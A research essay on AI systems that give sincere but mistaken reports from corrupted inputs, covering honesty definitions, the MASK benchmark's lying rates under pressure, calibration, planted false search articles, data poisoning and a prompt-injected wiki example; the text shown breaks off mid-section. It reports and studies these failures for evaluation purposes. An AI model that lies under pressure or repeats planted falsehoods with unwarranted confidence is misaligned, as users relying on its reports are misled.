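# Sincere but Mistaken Reports by AI Systems Given Corrupted Inputs

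## What a sincere but mistaken report is

A sincere but mistaken report is a false statement that the speaker believes to be true. People often make such reports, as when a clerk reads out a balance from a ledger that a colleague miscopied, or a guide gives directions from an old map. AI systems make them too. Companies and individuals use these systems to read documents, query databases and check instruments, and then act on the summaries. If someone forged the document or the instrument is broken, the system can reason carefully, report exactly what it concluded, and still mislead everyone who relies on it. The system has not lied in such cases, but sometimes it has been careless, and it can be hard to tell whether it was.

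### The jammed wind gauge

Suppose an AI system answers questions about the weather using a report it receives each morning from one station, which gives the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. One night the station's anemometer, which measures wind speed, jams and from then on always shows zero. Later, during a gale, a user asks whether it is windy. The system reads the wind speed in the report, concludes that there is no wind, and tells the user so.

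*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes such a station, but in its version the system learns of the jam. A capable system then stops repeating the reading and answers from how windy the place usually is, or from what the other measurements suggest. The reporter that never hears of the jam is a variation on this example. The paper's own example of an honest mistake comes from football. A referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and passes on their call that a player is offside. This time the linesmen are wrong, but nobody in the referee's position could have done better.

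The weather reporter's answer, "no wind," combines two claims: that the gauge reads zero, which is true, and that the air is still, which is false. The reporter saw the reading correctly but mistook it for the weather. Friedl and colleagues build the same distinction into their mathematics by assuming that an agent is never mistaken about what it observes, so it can be wrong only about what lies behind the observation.

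In this report, a model "believes" whatever it treats as true across neutrally worded questions and in its own reasoning, whether or not it has anything like a mind. Friedl and colleagues similarly represent an agent's beliefs as a model of what causes what, without reference to consciousness. A single answer is weak evidence of belief in this sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", a poor match between what models write and what they do when they act as agents. For example, if a reporter answers "no wind" but then warns that parasols may blow away when a user asks for help with a picnic, it does not believe its own answer.

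### How information reaches a language model

A system like the weather reporter now usually runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, a fragment at a time. The model's information comes either from training, which happens before anyone uses it, or from its context, which is all the text it has as input when it answers.

A developer first trains a model to predict an enormous body of text, then trains it on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as sample dialogues. The small set can have a large effect. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) looked for the origin of chatbots' stock denial of being conscious and found that it was almost absent from the bulk text but common in the sample dialogues. A falsehood in those dialogues could plausibly do more harm than the same falsehood scattered over the web. Corruption in training data can be accidental,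 such as a wrong date in an encyclopedia, or deliberate, as when someone writes a batch of pages so that future models will learn from them, which is a form of data poisoning. In either case, the model may retain the claim without any record of its source.

The context is more varied. It holds the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents the user pastes in. With retrieval, a search program finds pages or files and adds them. A tool result is the output of another program the model calls, such as a sum from a calculator, a row from a database or a reading from a gauge. Many systems also keep a stored memory, which is a set of notes from earlier sessions that software adds to the context later. When several models work on the same job, one model's report becomes part of another's input. The context also includes the model's own chain of thought, the reasoning it writes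 out before it answers, so a mistake in an early step can become a premise for later ones.

Any of these inputs can be wrong or out of date. A pasted contract may contain a digit that the scanner misread. Retrieval may fetch a timetable that the railway replaced last year, or a page that someone rewrote an hour ago. A tool may return yesterday's figures under today's date. A stored note may record that a client prefers Tuesdays after she has changed her mind. One model may summarize forty documents for another and omit the sentence that reversed the finding, and the second model never sees the documents. Outdated records caused similar errors well before language models. *Machine Testimony* (2017), by the legal scholar Andrea Roth, recounts how police databases in the United States kept warrants that the authorities had already resolved, and computers then reported to officers that a suspect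 had a warrant outstanding. Three such cases reached the Supreme Court between 1995 and 2012.

Language models also shift the work of judging sources from the user to the model. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts them with search engines, which rank existing documents and leave users to inspect several and decide which to credit. A language model composes one answer. If one of the documents behind that answer was bad, the model was in the best position to detect the problem, and the user may never learn that the document existed.

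Corruption at any of these points may be a fault, which nobody intended; tampering, where someone alters a genuine record; or fabrication, where someone makes up the whole record. For example, ice may stop the cups of the anemometer, a prankster may change 40 to 0 in the log, or a stranger may send in daily reports from a station that does not exist. The weather reporter receives the same characters in each case, but the information around them differs. Ice on the anemometer may leave the thermometer and the rain gauge working, so their readings may reveal the fault. Someone who invents an entire station can make all its readings agree, so catching the fabrication takes evidence from elsewhere, such as a second station or a record of who sent the report.

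### The contrast with hallucination

Corrupted input is easy to confuse with hallucination, the usual word for content that a model makes up itself, but the two differ in where the false content first appears. With corrupted input, a person can find it by searching the model's context or its training data. Suppose instead that the station's report arrives with the wind entry blank, and the model writes "light westerly, 8 km/h" because weather reports tend to contain phrases like that. The model introduced this error itself, since no instrument failed and nobody planted false data. The same is true when a model reads 12 and writes 21. Sincerity doesn't distinguish hallucination from corrupted input, because a model may go on to treat its own invention as true. The two problems also need different repairs. Replacing the anemometer fixes the jammed gauge but doesn't stop a model from filling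 in blanks.

It can be hard to tell a hallucination from a report that rests on a corrupted input. When a false answer comes from training, the model may have absorbed the falsehood or assembled it from true pieces. To find out which, one needs access to the training text and Šekrst's kind of tracing from that text through to the finished model. Stored memory can also complicate the distinction. If the model invents the westerly breeze on Monday, saves it as a note and reads the note on Thursday, its first report is a hallucination, but its second rests on a corrupted input.

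### Taking someone's word for it

Philosophers use the word "testimony" for any case in which one person learns something from what another says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* points out that much of what anyone knows about history, science or other people comes this way. Philosophers disagree about how much a hearer should check. One camp, in a line that goes back to David Hume, requires the hearer to have independent reasons for thinking the speaker reliable. C. A. J. Coady argues, against a strong form of this view, that most people lack the time and resources to confirm more than a little of what others tell them. He and his allies hold that a hearer may believe a speaker by default until some sign of error turns up. Their opponents answer that this rule would excuse believing an anonymous blogger. The question applies both to the weather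 reporter, which relies on the station, and to the user, who relies on the reporter.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey gives examples that show sincerity and reliability are separate. A creationist schoolteacher, following the textbooks, tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She does not believe it, yet on Lackey's view her pupils come to know it from her. In another example, an eye doctor tells a patient that the drops he has just given her will make her sight unreliable for three hours. He is a highly reliable source and, one assumes, perfectly sincere, but for some unknown reason the drops do not affect her. When she then sees a badger in the car park, her eyes are working and the badger is there, but she has good reason to doubt it. The doctor's position is close to the weather reporter's. His case also shows that a sincere error can both give the hearer a false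 belief and undermine her grounds for a true one. Similarly, a user who hears the gale after reading "no wind" may start to doubt what they hear.

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can testify at all. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that it cannot. They follow Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to take responsibility for defending it with reasons. They argue that machines cannot bear responsibility, so a machine's output gives nobody a reason to believe anything until a person accepts responsibility for it. Butlin and Viebahn, in *AI assertion*, set two conditions for a machine to assert something. Its outputs must have the function of describing things, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A language model that has only been pretrained fails the first condition.

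On the other side, *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that people already treat AI systems as informants whose word they weigh, not as mere sources of information like thermometers, at least on questions of fact or analysis. Some litigants have argued in court that a machine's output is really its programmer's statement. Roth replies that designing a machine to record events is not the same as witnessing them, and that programmers often cannot predict what their programs will do. For Roth, whether to test a machine's credibility depends on whether testing makes verdicts more accurate, not on whether machines have minds. The same approach seems right for the wind gauge. A user who leaves a boat untied because of the answer has relied on it, whether or not it meets Brandom's standard for an assertion. Sparrow and Flenady's argument is more relevant to who should pay for any damage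 to the boat.

### Four dangers, one of them dishonesty

Lawyers traditionally list four ways in which testimony can mislead a court. The witness may be insincere, speak ambiguously, have forgotten the event, or have misperceived it. Roth finds three counterparts to these in machines.

In machines, insincerity becomes "falsehood by design", as when Volkswagen engineers wrote software that made diesel cars report misleading emissions figures during pollution tests. A machine may also learn to produce false output because it serves a goal. In one experiment that Roth cites, robots competing for food came to suppress signals that would have led other robots to it. Ambiguity becomes "inarticulateness", as when someone puts a thermometer in front of an air-conditioning duct and a court takes the reading for the temperature of the room. Misperception becomes "analytical error", a broad class that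 includes programming bugs, poor assumptions and false inputs. For example, a breath-testing machine may register alcohol left in the mouth as alcohol from the lungs if the operator does not wait long enough after a suspect vomits.

Roth does not cover memory loss, reasoning that machines do not suffer from it. That was reasonable in 2017 for machines such as breath testers and DNA software, but it fits language models less well. When a long task exceeds the model's context window, software may cut or condense the earlier text, which can remove a qualification.

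| Danger in a human witness | Roth's machine counterpart | What it could look like in the weather reporter | Failure of honesty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | Falsehood by design | It concludes that a gale is blowing and reports calm, because training rewarded cheerful forecasts | Yes |
| Ambiguity | Inarticulateness | It writes "wind: none", meaning the gauge's reading, and the user takes this for the weather | No |
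| Memory loss | None | Its saved note keeps "wind zero" and drops "gauge due for repair" | No |
| Misperception | Analytical error | It takes the jammed gauge's reading for the state of the air | No |

The table is slightly too simple. A speaker can choose vague words in order to mislead, which is dishonest even if every word is true. Deception can also occur before information reaches the speaker. An AI system that gathered Volkswagen's test figures and summarised them faithfully would have been sincere but wrong, even though someone else had set out to deceive. If an overseer, meaning whoever checks the system's work, discovers a deception somewhere in the chain of reports, that alone doesn't show whether the model at the end of it was honest.

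Listeners can misunderstand how confident a sincere speaker is. Roth imagines an eyewitness who says he is "damn sure" about the man he picked out of a line-up. He means about 80%, but the jury hears 99%. Clearer wording could prevent this misunderstanding, but it would not correct a witness who is 99% confident when he should be only 80% confident.

An overseer who finds that the weather reporter was wrong should ask three separate questions: whether it said what it believed, whether it was as sure as it should have been, and whether it knew where its claim came from. The reporter did say what it believed. It was probably too sure, because it stated flatly that there was no wind based on one instrument, at a station where calm days are rare. It also didn't say where the claim came from. If it had written "the station's gauge reads zero", a user who saw the trees bending would have known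 to suspect the gauge.

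## Honesty: reporting what one believes

The weather reporter that answers "no wind" during a gale says something false, but it doesn't say anything it disbelieves. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a system as truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it believes everything it states, and undeluded if everything it believes is true. A system that is honest and undeluded must be truthful. A forged document can make a system deluded while leaving it honest, and its statements may then be false.

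A report can also be dishonest but true. Suppose the reporter trusts its jammed gauge, which shows calm weather, but announces a gale because training rewarded alarming answers. If there is a gale, the report is true by luck, but it is dishonest because the reporter doesn't believe it.

Evans and colleagues think a completely honest system may be possible. They don't expect complete truthfulness, because any system that says a lot will sometimes be wrong. They point out that a system that states nothing meets the definitions of both honesty and truthfulness, so developers need to aim for useful answers as well.

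Friedl and colleagues turn these definitions into mathematics. They describe a situation twice, each time as a diagram of what causes what, with probabilities attached. The true model records how the world works, and the agent's model records how the agent takes it to work. A question asks for the value of some variable Y, such as the wind. The answer y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if the agent's model makes y the most probable value, given everything the agent observes when it answers:

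P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | observations), for every possible answer ŷ

Here P stands for the agent's own probabilities, so whether an answer is honest doesn't depend on the actual value of Y.

Suppose the air is calm on 5% of days, the wind gauge always reads zero in calm air, and it jams at zero on one windy day in a thousand. The reporter knows this. When it sees a zero, it compares the chance of a calm day (0.05) with the chance of a windy day and a jam (0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095). The probability of calm is therefore 0.05 / 0.05095, or about 98%, so "no wind" is the honest answer even if a gale is blowing. If someone then tells the reporter that the gauge has jammed, the zero is no longer evidence about the wind. The probability of calm drops back to 5%, and the honest answer becomes "windy".

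This definition covers which answer the agent gives, but not how firmly. If the reporter thought a light breeze was 30% likely and every alternative was less likely, it would still be honest to assert "light breeze" without qualification. Friedl and colleagues chose this best-guess version partly because language models usually make assertions in ordinary sentences instead of listing probabilities.

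### When an honest answer is also a true one

Their football example shows two ways to make an honest mistake. The trusting referee, who passes on his linesmen's mistaken call, has an accurate model of the situation and gives the most probable answer. A second referee believes that someone has bribed his linesmen, so he thinks their signals show only which team they want to win. In fact his linesmen are never wrong, but when they report that a goal was onside, he discounts the report and disallows the goal. He is honest too, but he has all the information he needs and misjudges it.

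Their Theorem 4.1 gives conditions that rule out both kinds of mistake. In suitable environments, if an agent is in a position to guess Y correctly and is capable enough, its best guesses about Y are always right, so its honest answers are the same as its truthful ones. An agent is in a position to guess Y correctly if, whatever it observes, there is one most likely value of Y, and this value is almost always the true one. The proof uses an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which shows that as agents become more capable, their models of the world approach the true model. A capable enough agent's model therefore gives the true value a probability above one half, which makes that value its best guess.

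The trusting referee is not in a position to guess correctly, even on the 99 calls in 100 that his linesmen get right, because a signal from fallible linesmen always leaves some chance of error. Corrupted input creates the same problem. If the gauge reads zero both in calm air and when it jams, the same reading fits two states of the world, and a more capable reporter still couldn't tell them apart. Someone could have forged almost anything a language model reads, so the theorem's guarantee will seldom strictly apply to models in use.

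Other evidence, such as the station's reading of wave height in the harbor, may make the observations point to a single answer again. A reporter that still says "no wind" despite a reading of four-meter waves has made the same kind of mistake as the suspicious referee, since it had the evidence and misjudged it.

A forged reading is consistent with the assumption that an agent is never mistaken about what it observes. The model reads the forged zero correctly and is wrong only about the wind, which it has to infer. The assumption would fail if the model misread the log.

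### Measuring honesty with MASK

Friedl and colleagues also prove that training on feedback about behavior alone can't guarantee an honest agent, so developers need ways to measure honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures it using only what a model writes. Ren and colleagues keep 500 of the test's 1,500 examples private so they can detect whether developers have tuned a model to the public ones.

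Each example concerns one fact that the researchers have checked, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. They first give the model a pressure prompt, a realistic request that creates a reason to misstate the fact. For the poverty rate, this might be a request to write a press statement for an official who wants the figure to look low. They then ask the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts, they also ask two indirect questions. If the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief.

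Another language model extracts the value from each response, and a program compares these values. The model has lied if its statement differs from its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief differs from the truth. For example, a model that writes 5% under pressure and 11.4% otherwise has lied, while one that writes 5% both times has made an honest mistake. Ren and colleagues record evasive answers and inconsistent beliefs separately and count neither as lies.

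They tested 30 models that were in wide use in early 2025. Grok 2 lied on 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o on 44.5%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%, the lowest of the ten rates they list. No model was explicitly honest on more than 46%. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60).

The labels are fairly reliable. The researchers labeled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated result on 86.4% of them. After GPT-4o answered, they also asked it, without the earlier pressure, whether it had lied. Its replies matched their labels 83.6% of the time.

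Later results cover only a few models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B scored 53.6% for honesty, and adjusting its internal activations as it generated text raised the score to 81.2%. *Lies We Can See* (2026) applied the public part of MASK to 12 models that handle both images and text, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high.

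MASK probably undercounts lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that it checks one fact per example, while a model under pressure may lie about something else. An automated grader that read whole transcripts often found lies in ones that MASK had labeled honest. According to the paper, this is less serious when researchers compare how readily different models lie. It matters more to an overseer who wants to know whether one particular false weather report was a lie.

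### Which belief is the model's own?

MASK depends on removing the pressure without changing what the model believes. Ren and colleagues therefore avoid prompts containing claims such as "new evidence suggests", because these might change the belief they are trying to measure. Corrupted input changes beliefs in this way, so it is a hard case for the method.

Suppose an overseer wants to know whether the weather reporter lied when it said "no wind". She asks it a neutral question about the wind and leaves the station's report in the context. The model answers "no wind" again, so it seems honest. She then removes the report and repeats the question. The model now relies on background knowledge about the place and answers that it is probably windy, which makes its original statement look like a lie.

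The model's honesty should be judged against what it believes with the report in its context. On Friedl and colleagues' definition, honesty depends on everything the agent observes when it answers, including the report. Removing the report shows what the model would have believed without reading it, and changing one's mind after reading something isn't dishonest. Comparing the model's answers with and without the report is still useful, because the overseer can see from the difference that the report caused the error.

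But a neutral question asked with the report in the context can also mislead, because the model may repeat what the report contains without treating it as true. A related problem affects one category of MASK examples, in which the prompt privately gives the model facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that this category has no belief questions because the facts are already in the context. Treating those facts as the model's beliefs is reasonable when the model has no grounds to doubt them, but it would fail with a forged document. A model that recognized the forgery and told the user the truth would contradict the belief assigned to it and count as a liar.

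Indirect questions, like the request for help with a picnic, are a better test. The overseer can leave the report in place, ask how long this afternoon's ferry crossing will take, and see whether the model allows extra time for rough water.

Sometimes the evidence and the pressure come in the same text. A manager's memo might falsely state that a car's brakes passed inspection and also tell the model to reassure customers. Removing the memo would remove both. The overseer could delete only the order to reassure customers, but the model would then be answering a different memo from the one it received. I don't see a clean way to separate the two with questions alone.

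When a falsehood comes from training, there is no document to remove. The neutral questions therefore elicit the false belief, and MASK correctly records the model as honest but inaccurate.

### The objection that models have no beliefs

All of these methods assume that models have beliefs, which is controversial. Some object that talk of belief projects human psychology onto a program that produces text. If models have no beliefs, they can neither lie in the ordinary sense nor be sincerely mistaken.

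The strength of the objection depends partly on what a belief is. Friedl and colleagues describe two common views among philosophers. Dispositionalists define belief by how it corresponds to behavior, so a model that relies on a claim across many tasks may count as believing it. Representationalists look for an internal state that represents the claim.

Ren and colleagues cite evidence of such internal states. A model trained on the board game Othello represents the board internally, and Meta's Llama 2 models have structured representations of space and time. They also cite work showing that once a model encodes a fact, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, it uses that fact consistently across different prompts. In their own tests, larger models passed the consistency checks more often.

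This evidence doesn't settle the question. A model trained to maintain a false story could also answer consistently, and keeping track of a game board is much simpler than judging whether a document is genuine. But an overseer doesn't need a full theory of belief. Evans and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in suggesting that people treat a system as having beliefs when this is useful. They expect good methods for ascribing beliefs to predict the system's competent behavior and to correspond to the computations behind it. If an overseer can correctly predict the reporter's ferry advice by assuming it believes there is no wind, the assumption is useful whether or not the reporter has a mind.

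Evans and colleagues also define an AI lie without mentioning belief, as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. They make this more precise by imagining similar situations in which the facts or the speaker's information were different. Across these situations, a lie would follow the speaker's interests and have little connection to the facts. The weather reporter's "no wind" isn't a lie by this test, because the reporter's answers match the wind whenever the gauge works.

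### What developers ask for

Evans and colleagues recommend holding AI systems mainly to a standard of truthfulness, with allowance for errors that a system could not feasibly have caught. One reason is that honesty rules can miss deception by the people behind a system. In their example, a company's spokesperson says something she believes but other staff know to be false, so one might say that the company has lied even though she hasn't.

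They also warn of "strategic delusion". If a rule only forbids a system from saying what it disbelieves, a developer who profits from a falsehood can comply by making the system believe it. They note that this would be especially easy if someone could change the system's beliefs temporarily, when convenient. Text in a model's context can change its beliefs in this way. A car dealer could put a false fuel-economy figure in a sales model's instructions, and the model might then sincerely repeat it to customers.

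Anthropic's and OpenAI's published honesty rules are mostly about belief and intention. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written mainly by Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, describes the character and values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It says Claude should be "truthful", meaning that it should sincerely assert only "things it believes to be true". Evans and colleagues would call this honesty. The rule doesn't apply when a user asks for role-play or a persuasive essay, since both know the model isn't giving its own view.

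A model that believes a forged report and repeats it has followed the rule of reporting what it believes. But Askell and Carlsmith write that honesty also includes "refusing to deceive yourself", and they want Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has.

The honesty section of Claude's constitution has no separate rule for a sincere report that turns out to rest on a forgery. The constitution's advice on unreliable inputs is in the part about the different parties Claude deals with, where Anthropic asks Claude to use judgment about documents, search results and the output of tools. For example, Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool "unless there’s clear evidence it is faulty", but should be skeptical of unreliable websites. The section on harm adds that Claude's degree of responsibility matters, and gives the example of someone deceiving it into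 causing harm.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models not to make "intentionally untrue statements" or deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. A developer can explicitly override this default. The ban on lying doesn't cover sincere errors, because they aren't intentional. OpenAI also asks models to be forthright about their knowledge and confidence, which would give the weather reporter a reason to mention that it has only one gauge.

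Under a further rule, models should treat files, quoted text and tool outputs as untrusted by default. This rule mainly concerns who may give the model orders. The model should treat instructions in a web page as information and not automatically obey them, but the rule does not settle whether other information on the page is true. In one of OpenAI's examples, an attacker has altered a company's wiki page to tell staff to disable two-factor authentication. The assistant should notice that this contradicts normal security practice and check with the user. If the attacker had only changed a deadline, the assistant would have no suspicious order to notice, and the new date might look ordinary.

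In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 prompts to test how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec. Overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking, and honesty and transparency were among the areas that improved. The prompts are simple, everyday requests and don't yet include adversarial tricks or agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools and acts on the results. A model could therefore score well without being tested on forged tool results.

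## Calibration: confidence that allows for bad evidence

The weather reporter that announces "no wind" during a gale is honest, but it may be more confident than its evidence justifies. A speaker is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. A calibrated reporter that says "90% sure" on a hundred mornings will be right on about ninety of them. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) treats calibration as a more realistic goal than never erring. In its tests, commercial models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

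Two models can express equal confidence but deserve very different amounts of trust. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six recent models a quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro stated almost the same average confidence, 97.9% and 97.8%, but GPT-5.6-sol got 97.1% of the items right and Gemini-3.1-Pro only 84.3%. Fable 5 was underconfident, with an average confidence of 89.3% even though it also got 97.1% right.

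The Brier score combines confidence and correctness in one number. Let p be the speaker's stated probability of being right, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is the average of (p − y)² over all answers, and lower is better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses it to compare models on four-choice questions, where someone who guesses at random and says "25%" each time can expect a score of 0.1875.

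Exaggeration makes this score worse. If a speaker really thinks the chance of being right is q but states p, the expected score by the speaker's own lights is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Only the second part depends on what the speaker states, and it is zero only when p equals q. A speaker that thinks still air is 62% likely can expect a score of about 0.24 if it states 62%, and about 0.34 if it states 95%. So the Brier score gives a speaker a reason to state its real confidence, but that confidence may be badly wrong.

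### How much a zero reading proves

The central mistake with corrupted input is to assume a report is true when one knows only that it was received. If the weather reporter did this, it would be certain that the air is still. To avoid the mistake, it has to estimate how often it would receive this report on a still day and how often it would receive it on a windy one.

Suppose the wind blows at the station on 80% of days. A working gauge shows "no wind" on 95% of still days and on 5% of windy ones. A jammed gauge always shows it. Let j be the chance that the gauge is jammed, whatever the weather. On a still day, the reading "no wind" then has probability 0.95(1 − j) + j, which is 0.95 + 0.05j. On a windy day it has probability 0.05(1 − j) + j, or 0.05 + 0.95j. Bayes' rule weighs these by how common each kind of day is:

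P(still | "no wind") = 0.2(0.95 + 0.05j) / [0.2(0.95 + 0.05j) + 0.8(0.05 + 0.95j)]

| Chance of a jam (j) | Probability that the air is still | Honest best answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | Still |
| 0.1 | 62% | Still |
| 0.2 | 50% | A tie |
| 0.3 | 42% | Windy |
| 1 | 20% | Windy |

Even if the gauge never jams, a "no wind" reading justifies only 83% confidence, because the place is usually windy and the gauge sometimes misses the wind. If the chance of a jam, j, is above 0.2, a reporter that reads "no wind" should tell the user that it is probably windy.

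The reading is also evidence about the gauge. A working gauge shows "no wind" on 23% of days and a jammed one shows it every day, so if j starts at 0.1, a single "no wind" raises the chance of a jam to about 33%. If a jam lasts until someone repairs it and each day's weather is independent of the last, then after three such readings in a row the chance of a jam is about 90%, and the chance that the air is still today has fallen to 26%. A reporter that took each reading as confirmation of the one before would grow more confident that the air is still when it should grow less confident.

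Someone can estimate j for a wind gauge from its repair logs. Most web pages have no such log, so a model usually has to guess. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, removed the need to guess. They gave small open models four-choice questions with a hint from a predictor, and stated how often the predictor was right. If that rate is r, and the predictor's errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, then by Bayes' rule the hint should add log(3r / (1 − r)) to the log-odds of the suggested answer. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that the answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong.) The change is zero at r = 25%, where the predictor does no better than chance. Below that, the hint should count against the answer.

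The two models in this test, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B, moved substantially toward the suggested answer even when told that the predictor was right 25% of the time or never right. They did move away from an option when the hint was "the answer is not (X)", so they could act on a direct denial even though they did not act on a declared record of failure. This is close to a pure case of treating a hint as evidence for its answer regardless of what is said about its source. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

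### What an average conceals

A model can look well calibrated overall while being wrong about every forged input. Suppose a model makes 1,000 reports at 95% confidence, and 10 of them rest on forgeries and are all wrong. If the other 990 are right 95% of the time, the model is right about 940 times, or 94%. An auditor who compares 95% with 94% would probably call the model's calibration excellent. The forgeries raise the Brier score only from 0.048 to 0.056.

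Those ten reports are also unlikely to be a random sample. Ice jams a gauge regardless of who plans to sail that day, but a forger picks the invoice, safety certificate or weather report that is worth forging. So j varies. It may be 1% across all the station's readings, which would justify 80% confidence that the air is still, but 30% on a morning when a boat-hire firm with access to the log is fully booked, which would justify 42%. The reporter can use past faults to estimate the 1%, but they provide almost no information about the 30%. A forger can also leave a source accurate for months, so its record may be spotless when the first forgery appears.

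To measure calibration on bad evidence, then, someone has to plant the bad evidence and score those cases separately.

### Stated confidence around planted falsehoods

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built four fictional worlds with 15,476 linked articles, so that models had to search for answers rather than recall them from training. In half the runs, they put one false article at the top of the search results, while several other articles still gave the correct answer. One question asked for the maximum penalty under an invented law. At least four articles gave $2.5 million, but the planted one gave $8.7 million, cited a made-up study, and called the true figure a common misreading. In a representative failure, GPT-4o searched once, read the planted article, and answered $8.7 million at 90% confidence.

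GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% without the false article to 18.2% with it, and o3's fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. Their stated confidence stayed high, so their Brier scores got worse. The models also did little extra searching. GPT-5 averaged 6.6 tool calls per question with the false article and 6.5 without it, even though the prompt included a warning that some articles might contain fabrications and an instruction to compare sources. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it, though on only 50 questions. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

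In Shah and Ozgur's test, the models had to find the true articles, but in *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) supplied the correct passage. They gave small open models either that passage alone or the same passage with two false ones. On average, the models stated about the same confidence in both cases, although they were wrong more often when the false passages were included. To calculate expected calibration error, Liu and colleagues sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. This error rose by about a third in two Llama-based models. Irrelevant passages made the models more confident. In related tests, *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that calibration error got worse when none of the retrieved passages supported the right answer.

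Liu and colleagues then trained the models on about 2,000 examples, which improved their calibration. One rule behind the training is that a model faced with contradictory passages should give the answer and confidence it would have given with no passages at all. The rule is sensible if the model knows the subject, but it would let a forger cancel good evidence just by contradicting it. The weather reporter, for example, would go back to the 80% chance of wind whenever anything contradicted the gauge, even a prankster's note.

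The kind of tool also affects how confident a model is in its wrong answers. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked at questions that a small Qwen model got wrong with and without tools. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence in these wrong answers was 88% when it worked from memory and 95% after training to use a search engine. On competition mathematics, a code interpreter lowered its confidence in wrong answers from 97% to 87%. They attribute this difference to search returning noisy text, while running a program gives definite feedback that can expose an error.

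Xuan and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by changing the training reward. In the simplest version, a model earns one point for a correct answer and then loses the squared gap between its confidence and the outcome (the Brier penalty). A correct answer stated with zero confidence then earns nothing, the same as a wrong one, so they also tried a reward under which any correct answer scores higher than any wrong one. Training of this kind cut calibration error by up to 68%, and the gains carried over from a stored copy of Wikipedia to live web search. But a reward like this teaches a model how often its sources mislead it during training. An encyclopedia from 2018 presumably contains few forgeries aimed at the model, so the model would learn that j is small.

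More recent models also have this problem. Besides the chart quiz, Sánchez had agents built on models from six leading labs answer financial questions from a folder of documents. When he added irrelevant files to the folder, accuracy fell for all six, by between 4 and 18 percentage points. He reports that they stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. None of the files in this test were forged; the added ones just made the evidence harder to find.

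### Statistics that cannot be true

People have some defenses against being misinformed by others, which the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues named epistemic vigilance in 2010. Vigilance toward the source means asking who is speaking and whether they are competent and well-meaning. Vigilance toward the content means asking whether the message is consistent with itself and with what the listener already knows. The weather reporter is vigilant toward the source when it checks how old the gauge is, and toward the content when it notices four-meter waves.

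Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested vigilance toward content in more than a million trials. A model read a workplace message thread containing four estimates of a quantity, from a senior figure, an outside institution, an in-house analyst and a third-party reference, and then had to give its own. The quantity was customer retention for a venture capital firm, the return on an advertising campaign, or how common a disease was.

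Only the analyst's message changed in form, and it had six versions. One was a bare claim. Three gave the same sound description of method, with no statistics, valid statistics or impossible statistics. The other two described an unsuitable method in technical jargon, one with statistics and one without. Pradhan and Goley also varied how many of the other sources agreed with the analyst.

They measured the analyst's influence with a Source Preference Index:

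SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure, and c is the average of the other sources that took a side. An index of 0 means the estimate matched that average, and 1 means it matched the analyst's figure. In one thread, the others put customer retention at about 82% and the analyst put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated 52–55%, an index between 0.82 and 0.91.

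The statistics in that thread could not have been real. The analyst claimed a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400 customers, but an interval that narrow would require a sample in the millions. The advertising analyst reported a p-value of 0.00003 from a trial in 14 regions. There are 3,432 ways to split 14 regions into two equal groups, so a test that compares the result with every split can't produce a p-value below about 0.0003. The disease analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between sewage measurements and clinical cases, but measurement error limits that correlation to about 0.75.

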